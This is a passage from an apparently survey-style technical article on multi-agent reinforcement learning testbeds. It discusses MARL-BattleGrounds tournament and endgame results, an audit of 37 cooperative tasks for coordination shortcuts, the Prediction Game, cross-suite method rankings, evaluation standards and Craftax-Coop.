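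A higher-ranked team isn't always the harder opponent. Recurrent IPPO beat the second-ranked team, trained with a value-decomposition method called PQN-VDN, by 3.2 points per game, but beat the lower-ranked recurrent MAPPO team by only 0.6.

Designing the training reward was also difficult. A reward for winning comes very late, so the researchers added small rewards for kills, damage and useful healing. In early experiments, teams learned to hide near their starting edge, and most of the Priest's healing went to teammates already at full health. The researchers found both problems in the game's detailed statistics and changed the rewards to fix them.

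### Endgame scenarios

The tournament shows which teams are stronger, but not what each one cannot do. Hawili and colleagues therefore built eight positions in which a team is close to defeat but can still win within 5 to 10 steps. For each position, they checked that at least one sequence of actions wins against the scripted opponent used in these positions.

In one scenario, the Hunter has to stun the enemy Rogue and then stop attacking it, because damage would end the stun. The Priest has to heal the Hunter, who serves as bait for the enemy Warrior, even though the Priest has only 1 health left. This lets the Mage kill the enemy Mage, the Rogue and finally the Warrior.

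No team solved any scenario. The nine tournament teams won 23 of 18,432 games (0.12%), while agents choosing legal actions at random won 2 of 2,048 (0.10%). In seven of the eight scenarios, the enemy starts one kill from victory. In five of those seven, nearly all losses came within two steps, when the enemy killed the first weakened teammate it reached.

When a team fails all eight scenarios, it is unclear which skill it lacks, because every scenario requires good positioning and the ability to predict both teammates and opponents. The positions also differ from most play in training, and the winning moves may involve risks that would be unwise earlier in a game. For now, the scenarios can't distinguish strong teams from random ones, though they would make progress easy to recognise.

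### Strangers, a human expert and a language model

To test how well the tournament-winning team, recurrent IPPO, worked with others, the researchers replaced one of its agents with an agent of the same class trained by another method. They tried all 25 combinations of five classes and five other methods. In 24 of them, the team did worse by between 0.8 and 7.2 points per game. Four of the replacements made the team lose more games than it won.

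A replacement's strength didn't determine how well it worked with its new teammates. Agents from PQN-VDN, which ranked second, were among the worst partners, while agents from recurrent MAPPO were the best overall. Within each class, replacements that stood farther from their teammates generally hurt the team's performance more. This makes sense because healing and several protective effects work only at short range. The other four agents barely changed their positions for the replacement and kept to the convention they had learned about where to stand, even when it no longer worked.

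The game's lead developer, an expert player, controlled all five agents in three games against recurrent IPPO and won them 21–4, 20–8 and 21–1. To force kills, the expert used 89% of special abilities within four steps of a teammate using one. The figure for recurrent IPPO was 57%, about what chance would produce.

This comparison favours the human, because one person chose all five actions and could think for as long as needed, while recurrent IPPO's agents each decided separately. But some of the team's mistakes had nothing to do with coordination. Its Mage used its damage boost 16 times in these games, never with an enemy in range, whereas the expert's Mage had an enemy in range for 14 of its 15 boosts.

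The expert then played the Mage alongside four recurrent IPPO agents and won two of three games against PQN-VDN. The margins were within the normal range for recurrent IPPO, but the expert gave the partnership the lowest possible scores for fluency, trust and predictability. These results come from six games played by one person who helped design the game, so they are weak evidence about human players in general.

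Hawili and colleagues also had Qwen3.5-9B, a small language model, control a team. At each step, the model received a text description of what one agent could see and chose that agent's action. Its choices were legal 99.97% of the time, but it lost 77 of 90 games and drew the other 13. It chose not to attack in almost 95% of its legal replies, and its agents stayed more than twice as far apart as their opponents did. The model had no memory of earlier steps, and the researchers had switched off its extended reasoning. The result shows that following the rules doesn't by itself produce teamwork, but it doesn't show how well larger models would play.

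### Roles, timing and cost

Cooperative suites can also have roles. SMAC has healing units, and its agents learned when to retreat. But against a fixed enemy, a team can learn one schedule that works and keep using it. A learning opponent can adapt to any schedule, so the team may have to keep changing when it uses an ability and whom it protects. In hide-and-seek, the hiders first locked boxes to build forts and later locked them to stop the seekers from riding them.

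Statistics from MARL-BattleGrounds suggest that some kinds of teamwork matter more than others. Higher-rated teams died less often and stayed closer together, but they didn't kill faster. The share of normal healing that restored lost health rose from 46% for the lowest-rated team to 81% for the highest. Whether teammates attacked at the same moment had almost no relation to their team's rating.

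These patterns are tentative. They come from only nine teams, and because the three lowest-rated were scripts, some patterns may only reflect differences between scripted and learned play. After the researchers corrected for testing 138 measures, only one result remained significant: the scripts relied more on the Warrior's special ability for their kills.

All of this takes far more training than the 2 million steps typical of early SMAC papers. The hide-and-seek agents needed about 91 billion steps to discover box surfing. Kurach and colleagues trained for up to 500 million steps, running as many as 500 copies of the football game in parallel. MARL-BattleGrounds needs much less computing time because its simulator runs on a graphics processor. The PPO-based methods finished 250 million steps in about four hours on one consumer graphics card, although all the experiments, including the search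 for good settings, took 101.6 graphics-card hours.

Methods remain hard to compare even with faster simulation. The MARL-BattleGrounds tournament limits every entrant to 255 million steps and eight hours on the same type of GPU. However, it trains each submission only once, so the confidence intervals on its ratings account for variation between games but not between training runs. The ratings are therefore more reliable for ranking trained teams than for ranking the methods that produced them. A different training budget could also change the order, since recurrent IPPO was still clearly improving at 250 million steps.

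The game's designers supplied all nine entrants so far, and the first tournament open to others begins in January 2027. Because the average rating is always 1,200, a rating of 1,441 may then represent a different level of play as stronger teams replace weaker ones. Hawili and colleagues plan to release every entrant's trained policies, which will let researchers compare old and new teams by having them play each other.

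## What the testbeds share and where they differ

The table compares the testbeds at their usual settings. Researchers often change these, especially the number of agents.

| Testbed | Learning agents | Reward relation | Opponent | Hidden from an agent | When reward comes | Best placed to test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Spread | 3 | Mostly shared | None | Partners' velocities | Every step | Dividing up targets without messages |
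| Speaker-Listener, Simple Reference | 2 | Shared or mostly shared | None | The target it must reach | Every step | Forming a code |
| Simple Tag | 3 against 1 | Opposed between sides | Learning or frozen prey | Predators' velocities | On contact | Cornering a faster target |
| Simple Adversary, Simple Push | 2 or 1 against 1 | Largely opposed | Learning or frozen adversary | The target, from the adversary | Every step | Acting without revealing a goal |
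| Simple Crypto | 2 against 1 | Largely opposed | Learning eavesdropper | The message and, from Eve, the key | Every step | Communicating in secret |
| Pursuit | 8 | Shared | 30 random evaders | Cells outside a 7×7 window | On contact and capture | Surrounding a target |
| Waterworld | 5 | Individual | None | Anything beyond sensor range | On contact and capture | Meeting at the same place |
| Multiwalker | 3 | Shared | None | Neighbours' speeds | Every step | Steadying a common load |
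| Multi-Agent MuJoCo | 2 to 17 | Shared | None | Distant joints | Every step | Learning beside closely linked partners |
| SMAC, SMACv2 | 2 to 27 | Shared | Fixed script | Distant units | On every hit | Focusing fire and positioning |
| Level-Based Foraging | 2 to 8 | Shared or individual | None | Nothing, or distant cells | When food is loaded | Discovering joint actions |
| Multi-Robot Warehouse | 2 to 4 | Shared | None | Cells outside a 3×3 window | On delivery | Exploring with rare rewards |
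| Hide-and-seek | 1 to 3 a side | Opposed | Learning team | Anything out of view | Every step after preparation | Adapting to an adapting opponent |
| Google Research Football | 1 to 11 | Opposed | Script or trained team | Little | On goals | Coping with a change of opponent |
| MARL-BattleGrounds | 5 a side | Opposed | Learning teams and scripts | Enemies out of sight | At the end, plus training bonuses | Combining different roles |

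In most of the cooperative tasks, an agent can find out what it needs by moving closer or watching longer. Speaker-Listener and Simple Reference are exceptions, because only a partner can see the target. The last column lists the ability each task is well suited to test, but a high score doesn't prove that the agents have it, because they may have found an easier way to earn the reward.

### An audit of 37 tasks

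In 2026, Tessera and colleagues looked for such shortcuts in 37 cooperative tasks: three from the particle world, 12 SMAX battles, five MaBrax robots, 16 kitchens from the game Overcooked, and two-player Hanabi. In Overcooked, two cooks put up to three ingredients in a pot, wait for the soup to cook and deliver it. Hanabi is a card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own, so they have to exchange clues.

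As in the particle-world case study, the researchers trained teams with IPPO and MAPPO, with and without memory. They tuned the settings for each task, then applied four tests to the trained teams.

The first test is whether memory raises the return. A task passes if memory gives a statistically significant gain over matched runs without it and if the recurrent agents' histories help predict their actions.

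The other three tests use ratios like the earlier one for history use. Each ratio divides $I$, the amount by which some information reduces uncertainty about an action, by $H$, the uncertainty without that information. Here $\tau_i$ is agent $i$'s history before the current step, $o_i$ is its current observation and $a_i$ is its action.

| Question | Measure |
|---|---|
| Does a teammate's information help predict an agent's action? | $\dfrac{I(\tau_i,o_i;\,a_j\mid\tau_j,o_j)}{H(a_j\mid\tau_j,o_j)}$ |
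| Do agents coordinate at the same moment? | $\dfrac{I(a_i;\,a_j\mid o_i,o_j)}{H(a_j\mid o_i,o_j)}$ |
| Do agents coordinate over time? | $\dfrac{\sum_t I(\tau_i;\,a_j\mid\tau_j)}{\sum_t H(a_j\mid\tau_j)}$ |

Suppose that only one cook knows the recipe. What that cook has seen may help predict which ingredient the other picks up, and the first of these measures is meant to detect this. If one cook always waits at a narrow gap while the other goes through, their simultaneous actions are linked. If one fetches a plate because the other added the last onion a few steps earlier, one cook's action is linked to the other's later action.

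Estimates of these measures are rarely exactly zero, even for unrelated actions. Tessera and colleagues therefore shuffled each agent's actions within every episode and recalculated the measures. A task passes if the real value exceeds the average shuffled value for any agent in any of the four kinds of team.

| Suite | Tasks | Memory raises return | Teammate's information predicts actions | Coordination at the same moment | Coordination over time |
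|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle world | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| SMAX, original battles | 9 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| SMAX, random battles | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| MaBrax | 5 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Hanabi | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Overcooked | 5 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| OvercookedV2 | 11 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 11 |
| **All** | **37** | **16** | **26** | **24** | **30** |

The particle world is the only suite in which every task passed all four tests. In the other suites, at most five tasks could have passed all four: the four original SMAX battles in which agents coordinated at the same moment, and the one MaBrax robot that gained from memory.

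Agents' histories helped predict their actions in all 37 tasks, but memory raised the return in only 16. Tessera and colleagues conclude that agents often track past information that gives them no advantage. However, that count depends heavily on which tasks they chose. Memory raised the return in none of the 16 Overcooked tasks, but in 16 of the other 21 (76%).

### How far to trust the tests

The last three tests are easy to pass, so a failure is stronger evidence than a pass. If a measure contained no signal and each of the four kinds of team had a 50% chance of beating the shuffled average, at least one would beat it 94% of the time.

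The measure of teammates' information has a more basic problem. An agent that acts on its own observations chooses its action using only $\tau_j$, $o_j$ and chance. Once $\tau_j$ and $o_j$ are known, a teammate's observations can't improve a prediction of that action, so the exact value should be zero for every team of such agents. Positive values must come from how the researchers estimated the measure, with limited data and a stand-in for each agent's full history. These values may still reflect something real, because a teammate's observations will seem most useful when they contain information that is hard to recover from the agent's own. But the 26 passes don't show that agents needed their teammates' information.

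The same reasoning applies to simultaneous coordination. Two reactive agents choose actions independently given what each sees, so only teams with memory can have a true value above zero.

Coordination over time avoids this problem because its formula leaves out what the agent currently sees. A cook who watches a partner and responds will raise the measure. Two agents that react to the same event at different times will also raise it, because it detects dependence rather than causation.

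Tessera and colleagues describe their measures as diagnostic tools, not strict filters. As in the particle world, the results reflect learned behaviour, so the audit can't establish what a task strictly requires. A near-perfect score from a reactive team shows that the task doesn't need memory, but if the reactive team only ties with a recurrent team at a low score, memory may still be necessary to do better.

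### Overcooked, SMAX and Hanabi

Researchers often use Overcooked to test whether agents can work with partners they have never met. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) concluded that the game is unsuitable for this. They traced most failures to agents training on too few of the situations that can arise in a kitchen, rather than to subtle coordination problems. Hawili and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents trained together used only one of two pots, while people used both.

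According to *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026), the redesigned game limits what each agent sees, gives agents unequal access to the recipe and picks the recipe at random. In some kitchens, an agent can reveal the recipe by pressing a button, which partners can do without prior agreement. In others, partners have to agree during play on what their signals mean. Gessler and colleagues showed that even exhaustive practice across situations is not enough for agents to coordinate well in the new version.

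In the audit, the share of layouts that passed the test of teammates' information rose from 20% in the original to 82% in OvercookedV2. Tessera and colleagues take this as evidence that their measure works, since it detected a change the designers made deliberately. The six new layouts can't account for the whole rise, because even if all six passed, at least three of the five original layouts must have passed in their new versions, compared with one before.

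The comparison slightly favours the new game, though, because each new kitchen had four kinds of team that could pass, compared with two in each original kitchen. Both cooks see everything in the original game, which makes MAPPO and IPPO equivalent, so the researchers trained only IPPO there.

Hiding information should also make memory more useful, but memory didn't significantly raise the return in any of the 11 OvercookedV2 kitchens. Perhaps the cooks could see what they needed at the right moment, or perhaps the recurrent networks failed to learn what to remember. The audit's results are consistent with either explanation.

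SMAX had no rise like Overcooked's, with 67% of both the original and the random battles passing the test of teammates' information. Tessera and colleagues suggest that random units and positions may not have had the effect SMACv2's designers intended, which was to make teammates' knowledge more important. But there were only three random battles, so a different result in one of them would have changed their share to 33% or 100%. These battles also don't include the harder variant of SMACv2 in which only the first agent to spot an enemy is sure to see it.

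Memory helped in all 12 SMAX battles, with the largest gain on `2s3z`. But in SMAC's version of that battle, open-loop teams that knew only the time did as well as teams with normal observations. A recurrent agent may therefore benefit from memory because it can keep track of time, rather than because it works out what it can't see.

The memory result for Hanabi is the most surprising, because people have to remember clues to play it well. After 10 billion training steps, recurrent agents were ahead by a median of only 0.28 points out of a possible 25, a difference that was not significant. Tessera and colleagues attribute this to IPPO and MAPPO not using recurrent networks effectively.

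What the agents could see may also matter. In similar experiments in 2025, Tessera and colleagues let Hanabi agents see the entire discard pile rather than just its top card, and noted that other choices about what agents see might make memory necessary. The Hanabi agents did rely on what they saw, as their actions shared about 69% of the maximum possible information with their observations, compared with 22% in the random SMAX battles.

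### The Prediction Game

The 2025 study also introduced a small task, the Prediction Game, that shows how agents can succeed without the ability a task is supposed to reward. At every step, each of four agents chooses one of four actions and predicts what the other three will choose. Each agent sees only what its two neighbours did in the previous step. The shared reward depends on how many predictions are correct.

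Agents could earn the reward by studying one another or by settling on a convention, such as always choosing the same action. To find out which they did, Tessera and colleagues also trained blind agents, like those in MaBrax.

| Agents, trained with IPPO | Score with training partners | Score after two partners are replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | 9.97 | 4.80 |
| Reactive | 9.59 | 4.04 |
| Recurrent, blind | 8.94 | 4.57 |
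| Reactive, blind | 9.23 | 4.62 |

The blind agents had no evidence to base a prediction on, so their scores of about 9 must have come from conventions. The actions of the agents that could see depended little on their observations or memory, so they had mostly learned conventions too.

The researchers then replaced two of the four agents with fixed ones that cycle through the actions, starting at a random point in the cycle. All four scores fell below 5, which is roughly what a broken convention would produce. If an agent still predicts its one remaining training partner perfectly but can only guess what the two fixed agents will do, it gets $(1+\tfrac14+\tfrac14)/3$, or half, of its predictions right.

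The same networks learned to predict when the task required it. Recurrent agents trained from the start with the two fixed agents learned to recognise the cycles and predict the next action. Reactive agents did worse, and blind agents failed. Only the partners had changed, so Tessera and colleagues attribute the earlier lack of prediction to the design of the task rather than the learning method.

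A team that will always play together loses nothing by relying on a convention, which can even protect it from noisy sensors. Conventions become a problem when researchers treat the team's score as evidence that its members understand one another. Open-loop teams in SMAC and blind agents in MaBrax raise the same concern, although their returns were often lower than those of agents that used observations.

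### Do rankings carry from one suite to another?

In the nine-method comparison from 2020, no method was best everywhere. Papadopoulos and colleagues tested this further in 2025 with PyMARLzoo+, a software library that provides one interface to many suites. They compared 11 methods on 21 tasks without opponents, and gave every method the same number of training steps on a given task.

Several of the methods had become known for their results on SMAC or Google Research Football. EMC rewards agents for curiosity, MASER sets them intermediate goals, EOI encourages each agent to behave differently from the others, and CDS encourages variety while sharing useful experience. The table compares these four with more standard methods. In Cooperative Pong, two paddles try to keep a ball in play, and each agent sees only its own half of the screen.

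| Method | Foraging `7s-20x20-5p-3f` | Warehouse Tiny 4p, hard | Simple Spread, four agents | Overcooked, Cramped Room | Cooperative Pong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAA2C | 0.78 | 6.87 | −1,190 | 286.8 | −0.3 |
| MAPPO | 0.57 | 17.10 | −971 | 280.0 | 13.2 |
| QMIX | 0.01 | 0.00 | −1,278 | 0.0 | 199.6 |
| QPLEX | 0.00 | 11.73 | −767 | 86.7 | 197.8 |
| CDS | 0.00 | 27.37 | −809 | 186.7 | 197.1 |
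| EOI | 0.03 | 12.09 | −1,963 | 280.0 | −1.6 |
| EMC | 0.01 | 0.00 | −1,216 | 0.0 | 196.5 |
| MASER | 0.01 | 0.00 | −969 | 0.0 | 104.3 |

EOI, EMC and MASER performed worse than the standard methods on most suites, including several tasks with rare rewards where better exploration should have helped. According to Papadopoulos and colleagues, EMC and MASER base their bonuses on estimates of future reward, which are poor when agents rarely earn a reward and so misdirect the agents' exploration. EMC also took an average of 19 days to train on each warehouse task, compared with nine hours for MAA2C.

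Rankings sometimes reversed between environments. The three best methods in Cramped Room (MAA2C, MAPPO and EOI) were among the four worst of the 11 methods in Cooperative Pong. Rankings could also change with the number of agents. QPLEX had the best return on Simple Spread with four agents and the worst with eight.

Training length may explain part of this. Teams trained for 40 million steps in Cramped Room but only 5 million in Cooperative Pong, which may have been too few for on-policy methods such as MAA2C and MAPPO.

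The study gives stronger evidence that rankings change across tasks than that its ranking for any one task is right. Papadopoulos and colleagues mostly used each method's recommended settings or the library's defaults, though they report that tuning made no significant difference in preliminary tests. They also used five seeds and 75% intervals, which are about half as wide as standard 95% intervals for that number of seeds. QPLEX's score of 11.73 in the warehouse, for example, has an interval of ±10.81.

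The 2026 audit found a similar pattern with more seeds and careful tuning. A centralised critic raised the median return on all five MaBrax robots, by as much as 3,488 on Ant, but lowered it by 1.31 points in Hanabi. Researchers who compared MAPPO and IPPO on only one of these suites could reach opposite conclusions about the critic's value, depending on which suite they chose.

### Standards for a fair comparison

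In a 2022 review, Gorsane and colleagues proposed a standard evaluation procedure. A third of the papers they reviewed gave no proper measure of uncertainty, and about 40% of those from 2021 didn't test which part of a new method caused its improvement.

| Part of the experiment | Proposed default |
|---|---|
| Training length | 2 million steps for methods that reuse experience, 20 million for those that don't |
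| Independent training runs | 10 |
| Tests during training | 32 episodes every 10,000 steps |
| Final score | Best policy found in training, retested on 320 episodes |
| Uncertainty | 95% intervals for each task and for the suite as a whole |
| Reporting | All settings, code, computing needs, raw data, and results for every task |

The retest corrects for luck. If a team's true win rate stays at 50% throughout training and the researchers test it 200 times on 32 games each, its best result will be about 74% on average, because some tests go well by chance. Playing 320 new games with the chosen policy removes most of this inflation.

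Gorsane and colleagues recommend summarising results across a suite with the interquartile mean. They calculate its confidence interval by repeatedly drawing runs at random from each task's results and recalculating the mean. Combining evidence from many tasks can reveal a consistent difference that ten runs on a single task would miss. They also want researchers to tune all methods with the same computing budget, use more than one environment and include the best existing method of the same type.

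The number of runs needed is still a matter of judgement. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a study of Atari games in which comparing averages from five runs made a meaningless change look beneficial more than half the time. But *CRAX* found that runs beyond the fifth narrowed the intervals only slightly on most tasks. Five runs may be enough for a rough estimate of one method's score, but telling two similar methods apart takes more. An ordinary 95% interval from ten runs is about 40% narrower than one from five, if the spread between runs is the same.

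These rules can't ensure that a task tests the right ability. Ten runs of the blind agents in the Prediction Game gave narrow intervals around a score that didn't depend on observing others. Gorsane and colleagues also limited their proposal to cooperative tasks. In competitive tasks, researchers still have to decide which opponents to test agents against.

### Harder worlds or better small ones

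A designer can block the shortcut by hiding information, as OvercookedV2 does with random recipes and the Prediction Game does with random starting points. But the designer has to know what the shortcut is, and agents may find another.

Cross-play tests for conventions more directly, because it pairs agents from separate training runs. It requires more trained teams but no new task. However, Gessler and colleagues' findings make its results harder to interpret. If a mixed team fails in Overcooked, the agents may be unable to adapt to each other, or an unfamiliar partner may have led an agent into a part of the kitchen where it had never practised. Training the agents on a wider range of situations first would help distinguish these two causes.

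Held-out maps test whether a team has learned more than the layout it trained on. Hawili and colleagues compared 16 other multi-agent benchmarks and games and found that none reserves separate maps for the final test. A team that does well on new maps can still depend on familiar teammates, as recurrent IPPO did in MARL-BattleGrounds. Gorsane and colleagues recommend more tests of this kind but warn that randomly generated tasks can make research less precise, because progress becomes harder to track.

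Some researchers are instead building much richer worlds. *Multi-Agent Craftax* (Al Omari, Matthews and colleagues, 2025) introduced Craftax-Coop, in which three agents explore a randomly generated world with nine levels. A Forager gathers food and water, a Miner collects stone and ore, and a Warrior fights. Each can do things the others can't, so they have to trade; the Warrior, for example, needs stone from the Miner to make a stone sword. The team shares a reward whenever an agent achieves something for the first time in an episode, and a successful run can last tens of thousands of steps.

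After a billion steps, MAPPO, IPPO and a value-decomposition method had similar returns. MAPPO learned fastest at first but ended with the lowest return. Its agents traded the most and made the most stone swords, so trading more was not enough to raise the return.

Most of the agents died of hunger or thirst. The harm from not gathering food appears many steps later, which makes it hard to learn from. When Al Omari and colleagues added a small immediate reward for gaining food and water, and an equal penalty for losing them, MAPPO's return rose noticeably. Training for another 4 billion steps helped much less, adding only 2% of the maximum reward, and the agents reached the third level in fewer than 2% of episodes.

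The error bands show one standard error across three seeds. With so few seeds, a 95% interval would be more than four times as wide, so MAPPO's last place is uncertain. Craftax-Coop runs quickly for its size, completing 250 million steps in 52 minutes on one graphics card, but it still needs far more computing than a particle-world task.

The low scores in Craftax-Coop also show why a harder world isn't automatically a better test of cooperation. A team can fail because its agents don't trade, explore or eat, and the return alone doesn't distinguish these causes. The researchers had to watch the agents and change the reward to find one of them. Hu and colleagues raise a related question about variety, asking whether the differences between tasks are controlled and useful for diagnosis or the tasks are merely different.

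Small tasks make that kind of control easier. The Prediction Game is simpler than any of the standard suites, but it gave one of the clearest results because the researchers could change the partners while keeping everything else the same. Gorsane and colleagues also consider fixed, familiar tasks useful for making small, precise improvements to a method.

The particle world's results in the audit also support this view, despite the weaknesses of the tests. A useful next step would be to combine its private targets with partners from separate runs, then vary one factor at a time. Richer worlds are still necessary for studying problems that develop over many steps. In Craftax-Coop, failing to share water can kill a teammate many steps later, and a 25-step episode leaves little time for that.
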